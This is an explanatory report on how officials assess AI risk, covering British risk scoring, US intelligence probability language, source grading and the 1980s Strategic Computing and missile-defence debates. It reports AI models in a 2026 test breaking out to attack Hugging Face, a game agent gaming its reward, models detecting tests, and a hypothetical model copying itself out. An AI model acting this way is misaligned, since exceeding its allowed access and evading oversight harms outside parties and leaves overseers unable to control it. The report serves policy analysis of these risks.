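# How government and defence officials assess AI risk, and what makes a warning credible to them

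## What do officials mean by AI risk, and who warns them about it?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause serious harm through misuse, failure or loss of human control. Governments assess this risk mainly through their security establishments, meaning their defence ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies and security councils, and the standing advisers to these bodies. Outside government, the researchers, funders and campaigners of the AI safety movement also assess it, using different methods and often different terms. Officials receive warnings from this movement and from the companies that build AI. Few officials can test these warnings, so they have to decide whom to believe.

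Most of the warnings are about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. A growing share are about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little human supervision.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

World leaders at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, asked for a shared scientific account of the dangers of AI. The second edition of that account, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as lost jobs. It divides malfunctions into ordinary reliability failures and loss of control.

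Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out through testing, though it is hard to say how much practical obstacles would still hinder such a person. The risk of computer crime is less uncertain, because criminals and state-linked hackers already use general-purpose AI in their attacks.

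Some AI risks are accidents, in which nobody intends the harm. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes an AI agent in a computer racing game. Developers rewarded it for collecting points, expecting it to learn to win, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead. That fault was harmless, but people now use AI where a fault could do serious damage. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, lists AI trading that sets off a financial meltdown and command systems that accidentally start an exchange of strikes.

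A recent example of loss of control is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models hacked the systems around the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models broke in to try to satisfy the goal of the test, according to *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but observers told Booth that this was the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario.

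Whether the Hugging Face breach was a loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues keep the term for scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The breach probably falls short of that, because the models did not escape permanently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers cases in which people passively hand control over to machines. The loosest definitions even include a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", which seems fair. For following what officials argue about, the most useful definition is a middle one, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or reverse what they do. This includes the Hugging Face breach but not the chatbot.

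In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. They described the relevant behaviour as rudimentary and said researchers had seen it in the laboratory. Their judgement relied on evidence published before December 2025 and is now dated, because by July models were breaking into a company.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

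Officials also sort risks by size. CNAS ranks crises by how well a state can cope with them. Local authorities manage emergencies, and regional authorities manage disasters. A catastrophe causes large losses of life or economic damage, and even the highest level of state response cannot manage its effects at first. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation.

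CNAS advises security practitioners to attend to catastrophic risks before existential ones. It argues that catastrophic risks are less speculative, that the AI capabilities behind them are closer, and that many of them are versions of dangers the US government already plans for, such as nuclear escalation or a biological attack. An official can accept this advice without taking a position on extinction, which is probably part of its appeal. But the advice dates from June 2024 and rests partly on the more dangerous capabilities being further off, so it gets weaker as they get closer.

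The harm an AI incident does is a separate matter from its cause. One person misusing AI could in principle cause mass deaths, while the Hugging Face breach was a loss of control that did little immediate damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even a permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, though its framework covers only cases that do.

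Experts disagree sharply about whether AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Those who think it implausible believe either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Because these expectations are forecasts, an official who asks for evidence will get some but will still have to decide which forecast to accept.

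### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people on most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Brookings, which takes its definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how many researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence. An AI system that can do AI research would improve itself, the improved system would do the research better, and the process would speed up. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and many of the warnings about existential risk depend on it.

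The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, gave "superintelligence" a second meaning in the United States. In it, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", except in statutes. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reproduces the definition, under which SI means whatever federal law already calls AI. That is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, which includes spam filters. Trump also asked for a proposed definition to put into law, so the meaning may change again.

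Usage varies across government. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" in use at the State Department and the Department of Energy. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that meet or nearly meet the older, stricter definition. Readers of official documents need to check which meaning is intended, because Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence and the Department of Energy's awards to advance Super Intelligence refer to different things.

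### Who the officials are

"Official" covers people with quite different jobs. Elected leaders set policy and answer to voters. A member of the US House of Representatives is never more than two years from the next election, and a president never more than four. Political appointees, such as the US director of national intelligence, carry out the programme of the leader who chose them, and that leader can dismiss them. Career civil servants draft rules and manage budgets. They stay on when governments change, and they remember how earlier warnings turned out.

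Military officers answer for the people and weapons under their command. They may change posts every two or three years, but the equipment they help choose can stay in service for decades. Intelligence analysts are supposed to have no policy to defend. They estimate what is happening or likely to happen, over periods ranging from a day to a generation, and how sure they are. Legislative staff write bills and prepare members for hearings. Many of them cover a dozen subjects and have perhaps an afternoon to spend on AI risk.

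So a warning that suits one official may be useless to another. An analyst can work with a one-in-twenty chance of disaster in fifteen years, but a commander may reasonably ask what to do differently now.

"The government's view" of AI risk may also be several views. In theory, a single line of authority runs from the American people through their elected president to the warfighter, with commanders, directors and agency heads accountable along the way, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on AI in national security. In practice, many offices share the work. Another White House fact sheet from the same month, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the secretary of homeland security is to consult the budget director and the national security adviser,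 among others, on defending federal computer systems. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a working group of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the cyber defence agency CISA. These bodies have different missions, and there is no reason to expect them to rank the dangers alike.

Officials' views also change over time. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Trump administration first gave technology firms a fairly free hand, then issued two directives in June 2026 that pointed towards more caution. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent safety testing after the Hugging Face breach. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, but that does not show what their officials thought.

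### Who warns them

Academic scientists are among the most prominent people warning officials about AI risk. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and his senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, other AI researchers who have warned about advanced AI.

Warnings also come from inside the companies. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that superintelligence was coming soon and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, named existential risk to humanity among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering.

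Think tanks put technical arguments into language closer to that of government, but their messages differ. CNAS urges preparation for catastrophes. Brookings argued in 2025 that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, and disclosed in the same piece that Meta is one of its donors.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, has supplied much of the money and many of the staff for AI safety work. People disagree about whether this association helps or hurts the argument for AI safety. Philanthropists outside the movement also fund research and advocacy. Protest groups such as PauseAI hold demonstrations, often outside the offices of AI companies.

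These groups overlap and sometimes issue joint warnings. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The people who warn officials about AI risk range from insiders, whom officials routinely consult, to outsiders, who have to ask for a hearing, with no sharp line between them. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped to run the secretariat. The writers came from universities, think tanks and independent research groups, and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.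 People also move between government and outside groups. Jason Matheny worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for the study of existential risk, before he directed the US intelligence community's research agency. He later founded a think tank, served in the White House, and became head of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon.

### Trusting a source, believing a claim, and acting on it

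A credibility signal is an observable feature of a source or message that an official uses to judge whether to believe it. It may be a job title, a record of good forecasts, the name of an institution on the cover, or something the speaker loses by speaking.

A legislative assistant might have a day to brief a senator on a claim that a new AI model could help someone make a pathogen. Checking the claim directly would take knowledge of both biology and machine learning. It might also take important information that companies have reasons to keep to themselves, as Bengio and colleagues note. Access to the company's tests would not settle the matter, because results before release are a poor guide to how a model behaves in the world, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. The assistant will therefore look at who is making the claim and who disagrees.

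Some officials can check more for themselves than others. According to heise online, the NSA is to evaluate new models against a secret benchmark. A legislator without access to the benchmark has to trust the NSA's verdict, so its credibility depends partly on the agency's name.

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, cited AI companies' own warnings when he criticised the change of name to Super Intelligence. *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*, a Vietnamese news report from Báo Hà Tĩnh, describes his argument that the companies building the most powerful systems are themselves warning that the technology is outrunning its safeguards. These warnings carry weight because the companies might seem to have every reason to keep quiet. A sceptic could answer that a prospectus lists dangers because securities law requires it and investors may sue over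 an omission, so the same warning could come from honest alarm or legal caution.

A source's credibility is separate from the plausibility of its claims. An official may regard Hinton as honest and expert but still find human extinction from AI far-fetched. Another may have a low opinion of protesters but accept their claim that AI systems can escape a test after the Hugging Face breach.

Believing a warning does not always lead to action. In 2025 Brookings accepted that superintelligent AI could be extremely dangerous, but recommended putting most effort elsewhere because it thought such systems were remote. Officials may also lack the authority or budget to respond, or fear moving too soon. Bengio and colleagues call this last problem the "evidence dilemma", in which early action can lock in measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave a society exposed. Officials can also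 act on a claim they think is unlikely. Defence ministries have long prepared for wars they did not expect to fight, and some experts hold that loss of control merits attention because it would be so severe, even if the odds are uncertain.

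## How does a government formally rate a risk like this?

Some governments have written procedures for deciding which unlikely events to prepare for, and Britain publishes much of its own. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), released on 14 July, rates the likelihood and impact of dangers ranging from floods to terrorist attacks. It is the public version of an internal document, the National Security Risk Assessment.

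### How Britain scores a risk

In the 2023 edition, each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which estimates how likely the event is and how much harm it would do (Cabinet Office, *Risk assessment methodology*, 2023). Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the estimates.

The owner starts by writing a scenario, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls the "reasonable worst case". This is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill with an unknown disease.

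The government then rates the likelihood in one of five bands. Band 1 is below 0.2%, band 2 is from 0.2% to 1%, band 3 is from 1% to 5%, band 4 is from 5% to 25%, and band 5 is anything higher. The figure is the chance of the event happening in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but in the next two years for malicious risks such as cyber attacks, because those threats change faster.

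Impact also runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Assessors consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services and the economy, and the score depends mainly on the most severe consequences. The pandemic gets a 5 for impact and a 4 for likelihood, which the guide labels "High".

A national power outage and a failure of the water supply both score 5, the maximum. Human extinction would get the same score. The argument that extinction belongs in a class of its own matters a great deal to parts of the AI safety movement, but it has no effect on the score.

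### Where AI sits

These scores apply to acute risks, which are events with a beginning and an end that call for an emergency response. The government classes AI, like climate change and antibiotic resistance, as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life.

The UK government does not place chronic risks on the grid. In its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, it explains that probability-based assessments work less well for systemic, lasting problems, so it uses workshops, scenarios and maps of how one risk feeds another. The AI entry, one of 26, focuses on the most capable models. It covers biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks, the possible design of biological weapons and the prospect of an AI arms race, but does not mention loss of control over AI.

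AI still affects the acute scores indirectly. Whoever owns an acute risk has to show how chronic risks make it worse, and the guide gives the example of AI automating cyber attacks and making them easier for beginners. This works well for misuse, where AI adds to a danger that already has an owner, but less well for loss of control, which has no older risk to be counted under.

In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered a written question in Parliament about whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he did not commit to including them. He pointed to AI's listing as a chronic risk and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include such scenarios, but he gave no rating for them. The July guide still treats AI as a chronic risk, and loss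 of control is not among the new risks it describes.

Ministers can also plan with the scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which offers them because the course of AI "remains highly uncertain". The five scenarios range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off that brings growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks", according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A department can test a policy against all five without deciding which is most likely. But the exercise does not show whether the Treasury should spend its next pound on AI or on flood defences, which is the kind of comparison the grid is for.

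Officials would need to define loss of control before they could place it on the grid. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, identifies the lack of a shared, usable definition as an obstacle. Under the loosest definitions, loss of control happens all the time and does little harm, so it would score 5 for likelihood and perhaps 1 for impact. Under the strictest, it has never happened and would score 5 for impact, but experts disagree about its likelihood. Two departments using different definitions could therefore both follow the method correctly and place loss of control in opposite corners of the grid.

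Speed also complicates the rating. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and maps the steps from each hazard to the harm. Under the British categories, gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions, looks like a chronic risk, while sudden loss of control would be an emergency and therefore acute. If that is right, classing AI as chronic deals with only the gradual kind.

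### A 10% chance in ten years

If a scientist tells the Cabinet Office that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, someone has to convert that figure, because the register uses periods of two and five years.

The simplest assumption is that the danger is the same every year. If the chance of getting through all ten years safely is 90%, the chance of getting through five is the square root of 0.9, or about 94.9%, which leaves a 5.1% chance of catastrophe. Over two years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^(2/10), or about 2.1%.

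If the catastrophe is an accident or a loss of control, the five-year figure of 5.1% applies, which puts it in band 4. With an impact of 5, it falls in the same square of the matrix as the pandemic. If the catastrophe is deliberate misuse, the two-year figure of 2.1% applies, which puts it in band 3, one band lower for the same yearly probability.

The higher placing also depends on a finer distinction than anyone can make when estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. If the scientist had said 9.7% instead of 10%, the five-year figure would have been just under 5%, which falls in band 3.

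A bigger difficulty is that most people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable. The table keeps the scientist's 10% risk over ten years and changes only how that risk is spread across the years.

| How the danger changes | Next two years | Next five years | The five years after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2.1% (band 3) | 5.1% (band 4) | 5.1% (band 4) |
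| Rises in a straight line from zero | 0.4% (band 2) | 2.6% (band 3) | 7.6% (band 4) |
| Doubles every year | 0.03% (band 1) | 0.3% (band 2) | 9.7% (band 4) |

The last column assumes that no catastrophe happens in the first five years. If the danger doubles every year, an official who follows the method correctly will put the risk in band 2 today, although the scientist's warning is as grave as before. Later editions would move the risk to a higher band, but by then there would be less time for slow preparations, such as training inspectors or passing laws.

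Assessors can check an assumed flood rate against past floods, but AI catastrophes have no past cases. Their absence so far is only weak evidence of a low rate. If the yearly chance were constant and as high as 26%, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of ten years in a row without a catastrophe.

Before any of this arithmetic, the method requires the owner of the risk to decide whether the scientist's catastrophe is a reasonable worst case or an extreme to leave out. Experts disagree about this, and an owner who sides with the sceptics will exclude the catastrophe before assigning it to any bands.

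### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

American intelligence analysts express the same kind of judgement in words. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) known as ICD 203, sets seven terms for them to use, each with an alternative, and assigns a range of probabilities to each.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
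| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scientist's 10% in ten years is "very unlikely" on this scale, and so is the five-year figure of 5.1%, which the British guide rates "High". Both labels are reasonable. The British one presumably reflects how a risk compares with other national emergencies, most of which are improbable in any given five years, while the American one describes the chance alone. But a minister who heard only "High" and a senator who heard only "very unlikely" would form opposite impressions of the same probability.

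The American scale also has no term for probabilities below 1%, such as a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction. The British bands distinguish risks above 0.2% from those below it.

ICD 203 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the evidence, the reasoning and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. For the scientist's claim, a compliant version might read: "An AI catastrophe by 2036 is very unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement, because there are no past cases and the estimate depends on how capable future systems become." The analyst should also state the assumptions, consider alternatives, and name developments that would change the judgement. One such development would be a model copying itself out of a company's computers and staying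 at large.

The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper that dates from 2019, complained that the directive had never defined the confidence levels. Agencies mostly agreed on high, moderate and low but differed on the criteria. All of them gave most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the chance of deception. Many products seemed to use "moderate" by default.

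That disagreement matters for AI because the sources are often eminent and the question is very hard. An agency that looks mainly at sources could have moderate confidence in the scientist's claim, while one that also counts assumptions would probably have only low confidence.

Likelihood and confidence are also less independent than the two sentences make them look. The National Intelligence University gives the example of an analyst who says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then reports low confidence, which it calls nonsensical. A near-certain forecast leaves little room for error, so it needs good grounds. The same objection applies to telling a president, with low confidence, that there is "almost no chance" of an AI catastrophe in two years, because ruling something out so firmly also needs good grounds.

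The directive's standards are also hard to apply consistently. In *Better Together*, fifteen raters used criteria based on ICD 203 to judge 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. Individual raters were unreliable even after training, but their pooled ratings had good to excellent reliability. The paper recommends at least three raters for each report. One reviewer's opinion of an AI risk assessment is therefore weak evidence of its quality, and real problems are harder than invented ones.

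### Grading the source and the claim

Analysts often receive reports that already carry a grade. British naval intelligence devised the usual system during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it. Officers grade the source with a letter, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if they cannot judge its reliability. They grade the information with a number, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they cannot judge its truth. They are supposed to choose the two grades independently.

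The letter depends on the source's record. The scientist may have an excellent record in machine learning, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so the strict grade is F. There is also nothing to compare the claim of a 10% chance in ten years against, so it gets a 6. The warning is therefore rated F6, even though it is one of the most important an official could receive.

An F6 means that officials cannot judge the scientist's reliability or the claim's truth by the usual checks, but a reader in a hurry may take it for the worst possible grade, since F and 6 come last. The system suits reports of things that have already happened. OpenAI's account of its models breaking into Hugging Face might get a B1, because OpenAI knows its own tests and Hugging Face had detected the break-in independently. Someone warning officials could reasonably start with the B1 report and present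 the forecast as an inference from it.

Experiments suggest that people do not use the two grades as the system intends. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed combinations of grades to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 people outside the profession. Participants rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each combination would be, and how likely they were to use it.

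Better grades of either kind raised every rating. When the grades conflicted, analysts rated improbable information from a completely reliable source (A5) as more trustworthy than confirmed information from an unreliable source (E1), but they rated the E1 information as more accurate. The grades were the same both times, so the wording of the question changed which grade counted for more. Analysts' willingness to use the information followed their accuracy ratings most closely. This hints that a trusted name may lead officials to respect a warning without leading them to rely on it, though the participants were rating codes alone and not real reports about AI.

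Kelly and colleagues also asked most of the questions twice to see whether people answered consistently. An earlier experiment had found analysts less consistent when the two grades conflicted. Using a different measure of error, Kelly and colleagues found them least consistent when the grades matched, and they suspect that the scoring method explains the earlier result. It is still unclear which combinations of grades produce the most inconsistency, but researchers have seen inconsistency since at least 1975. In an experiment from that year that Kelly and colleagues describe, US Army captains used the grades in two different tasks, and about a third of their answers did not clearly line up.

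Officers who assign the grades tend to pick matching pairs, such as A1 or B2, and they seem to let their view of the source influence their view of the information. An officer who admires the scientist might well write B2 where the rules require F6, and one who thinks the scientist is a crank might write E5.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

The United States has also tried to rate AI against other catastrophes. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. If the annual risk stayed constant, the scientist's 10% chance over ten years would become 27% over 30, which would move its rating from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

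*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the department commissioned from RAND, covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It gives firm figures for some of these. A supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years, and an asteroid big enough to devastate the whole planet hits about once every 10 million years.

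They gave no figure for AI. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and said that it depends partly on what people decide about the safety and use of AI systems. They found little empirical evidence about either the likelihood or the consequences, and little rigorous modelling to make up for the lack. They could not say with confidence how much the risk would change over the next decade. They were more definite about the consequences, saying that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and possibly leave people disempowered.

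Nuclear war, like AI risk, lacked a dependable probability estimate. Estimates of its chance this century ran from negligible to more than 80%, but states plan for it anyway. Unlike with AI, scientists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well, so planners know what they are preparing for even if they do not know how likely it is.

Willis and colleagues compared the six risks by asking the same questions about each: what process lies behind it, what its consequences are, what people could do, and how good the evidence is. They decided against using probabilities as the main basis for comparison because doing so "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Following a risk step by step lets analysts see which parts of the chain of events they understand and look for places to intervene. With AI, a planner may have no idea how likely a catastrophe is but can still see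 that human oversight of high-stakes decisions, or the ability to withdraw a faulty system, would break the chain.

Their list of possible measures for AI includes both of these and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. Under response and recovery, the entry for AI is "not applicable", because how a catastrophe might unfold was too uncertain. That fairly described the field in 2024, but it is an uncomfortable answer for an emergency agency. By 2026, researchers were writing incident plans for loss of control.

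### Whether a probability of extinction can guide policy

Some critics go further than Willis and colleagues and argue that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable for policymakers to use at all. They reason that reliable probabilities come either from past cases, as with floods, or from tested theory, as when astronomers calculate the path of an asteroid. Extinction from AI has no past cases, and no theory comparable to the laws of motion describes how advanced AI will behave.

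That leaves expert judgement, which people normally learn to trust by checking a forecaster's record. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, anyone can count how many were wet. Nobody can do this for an event that would happen at most once and leave no one alive to check the forecast. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 20%, no record shows whose judgement is better. Putting either number in a memo makes a guess look like a measurement, and a minister can support almost any policy by choosing which expert to cite.

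The usual reply is that refusing to give a number still implies one, because leaving the expected harm blank adds nothing to the total, just as a probability of zero would. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, examines this problem in cost-benefit analysis, which works well only when analysts can put reasonably confident probabilities on harms. He counts runaway AI among the catastrophes for which this may be impossible, and warns that ignoring or marginalising them could seriously skew the result.

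A safety measure might cost £100 million and halve the chance of a disaster costing £1 trillion. On average, it would pay for itself if the chance of the disaster without it were above 0.02%, because half of 0.02% of £1 trillion is £100 million. A minister who rejects the measure is acting as though the chance were lower than that, even if nobody in the department has written down a number.

The reply is right that a decision about spending involves some view of how likely the disaster is. But the decision does not quite show what that view is, because the minister may doubt that the measure would work or have a better use for the money. American analysts are likewise expected to reach a view, since under ICD 203 they should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

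How much the unreliability matters depends on what the measure costs. At £100 million, a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1% and a worried scientist who puts it at 10% should both pay. At £20 billion, the chance has to be above 4%, so only the scientist should. Rough numbers can therefore justify cheap precautions, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents, but they are a poor basis for expensive ones, such as a long halt to AI development. The method works even less well for extinction. Any price put on the loss of all human life will be so large that a minuscule probability could justify almost any expense, and few officials would accept such a calculation.

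An official can, however, use a range instead of a single figure. A range with reasons for each end is enough to identify which measures are worth their cost at both the low and high estimates. The step-by-step method of Willis and colleagues similarly lets planners test a proposed measure against different ways a catastrophe could unfold and revise it where it fails.

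## How did defence and intelligence bodies treat AI risk before 2023?

Before any government tried to compare the risk from AI with the risks from floods and pandemics, officials usually asked a panel of experts how far to trust the technology. The US Department of Defense convened one in 1985 to study whether computers could run a defence against nuclear missiles. In 2016 it asked another how close AI had come to general intelligence. Outsiders were warning of catastrophe both times. In the 1980s they feared that missile defence was too hard for computers and that they would fail at it. By the 2010s the fear was that AI would become too capable to control.

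### Strategic Computing and its critics

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, set out a programme to build computers that could see, understand speech, plan and reason. The plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. The first projects were a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage battles for an aircraft carrier and its escorts.

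DARPA wanted these machines because ordinary military computers could not handle unexpected situations. Its planners described an automatic aircraft-tracking radar used in a recent war. Enemy pilots learned to approach in groups of four, then split up in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it lost them all. Engineers at home needed several days to write a fix and get it to the radars.

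DARPA concluded that the military needed computers that could adapt by themselves. But the story also supports the more cautious conclusion that designers should leave less for computers to decide, because they cannot foresee everything an enemy will do. DARPA's planners acknowledged that commanders were worried about the role of autonomous systems as peace turned into war, when the rules on opening fire can change quickly. They still expected a defence against nuclear missiles to rely almost completely on automation because it would have to react so fast, even though the decisions would be complex and unpredictable.

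Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a 1981 mailing list at a Xerox research centre in California, where some computer scientists were worried about nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes a debate among CPSR's members about whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Its first president, Brian Smith, favoured the technical argument, and in its early years the group mostly kept to it in public. This made sense because computer scientists know more than most people about how programs fail, but no more about whether a war is just.

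In 1984 Smith and two other leaders of the group, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated. They therefore opposed using AI for decisions where a mistake could be devastating. Their warning did not depend on a forecast of how capable AI would become, because even a simple system could start a nuclear war if people gave it enough authority.

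CPSR's members were only partly outsiders to defence work. Ornstein had worked on SAGE, a computerised air-defence system, and the military funded much of American computer science. Finn and DuPont think the group gained authority because its members questioned their own profession's products and made some sacrifices to do so. Some lost research opportunities, and a major computing conference refused the group a booth.

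Other computer scientists supported the programme. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an assessment in the leading computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, called it ambitious and perhaps overscheduled "but basically sound". DARPA carried on, and by 1993 the programme had cost about $1 billion. Its machines were far from ready for battle. *Time* reported that the self-driving vehicle, a $900,000 prototype, confused shadows with logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got mixed up at intersections.

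### Parnas resigns from the missile-defence panel

President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles in March 1983. The Strategic Defense Initiative, widely known as Star Wars, would use sensors and weapons on the ground and in space to destroy Soviet missiles and warheads in flight. Its managers asked a panel of computer scientists what computing it would need. One member, David Parnas, resigned on 28 June 1985 because he had concluded that nobody could build software the country could trust with the job.

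Parnas (1985) gave his reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, starting with how software differs from older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier load makes a bridge bend slightly more, and engineers have mathematics that lets them rule out surprises. But a program moves between an enormous number of separate states. A tiny change in the input can completely change the output, and nobody can test every state.

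Programmers usually find errors in software by using it, then fix them. Parnas mentioned the helicopters that took programmers out to Navy ships, and the debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. He argued that this would not work for missile defence, because designers would not know exactly how enemy missiles and decoys behaved until the day of the battle. Nobody could run a realistic test beforehand, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to correct a program. Even if the software happened to be good, nobody could ever be confident that it was.

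Parnas did not think AI would help with missile defence. The fashionable method then was the expert system, in which programmers interview human experts and turn their rules of thumb into code. He objected that these rules are often inconsistent and incomplete. Programmers add a new rule whenever the old ones fail, which makes the program's behaviour hard to predict. He also doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, which would leave programmers with no experts to interview.

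Commander James Offutt, an official in the missile-defence office, conceded to the New York Times that it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). But he said that the purpose of the research was to find better techniques, and that computer simulation could provide a realistic test.

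The rest of the panel reported in December, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). They judged that technology that could arrive in the next several years would be enough to build the necessary hardware and software, though they called battle management and communications the project's "paramount" problem. They agreed with Parnas that there are hard limits to how complex and reliable software can be, and proposed designing the defence around those limits. If its parts needed less coordination, engineers could test small parts and infer how the whole would perform.

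The two sides also had different standards of success. Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which would take a defence that almost never failed, and Parnas judged the project by that goal. The panel, which did not expect early versions to be near-perfect, thought a defence would be useful if it stopped enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. Software that nobody fully trusted might do that, so an official could accept most of what Parnas said about software and still fund the research. The United States never built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so nobody found out whether the panel's design would have worked.

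### What his standing added

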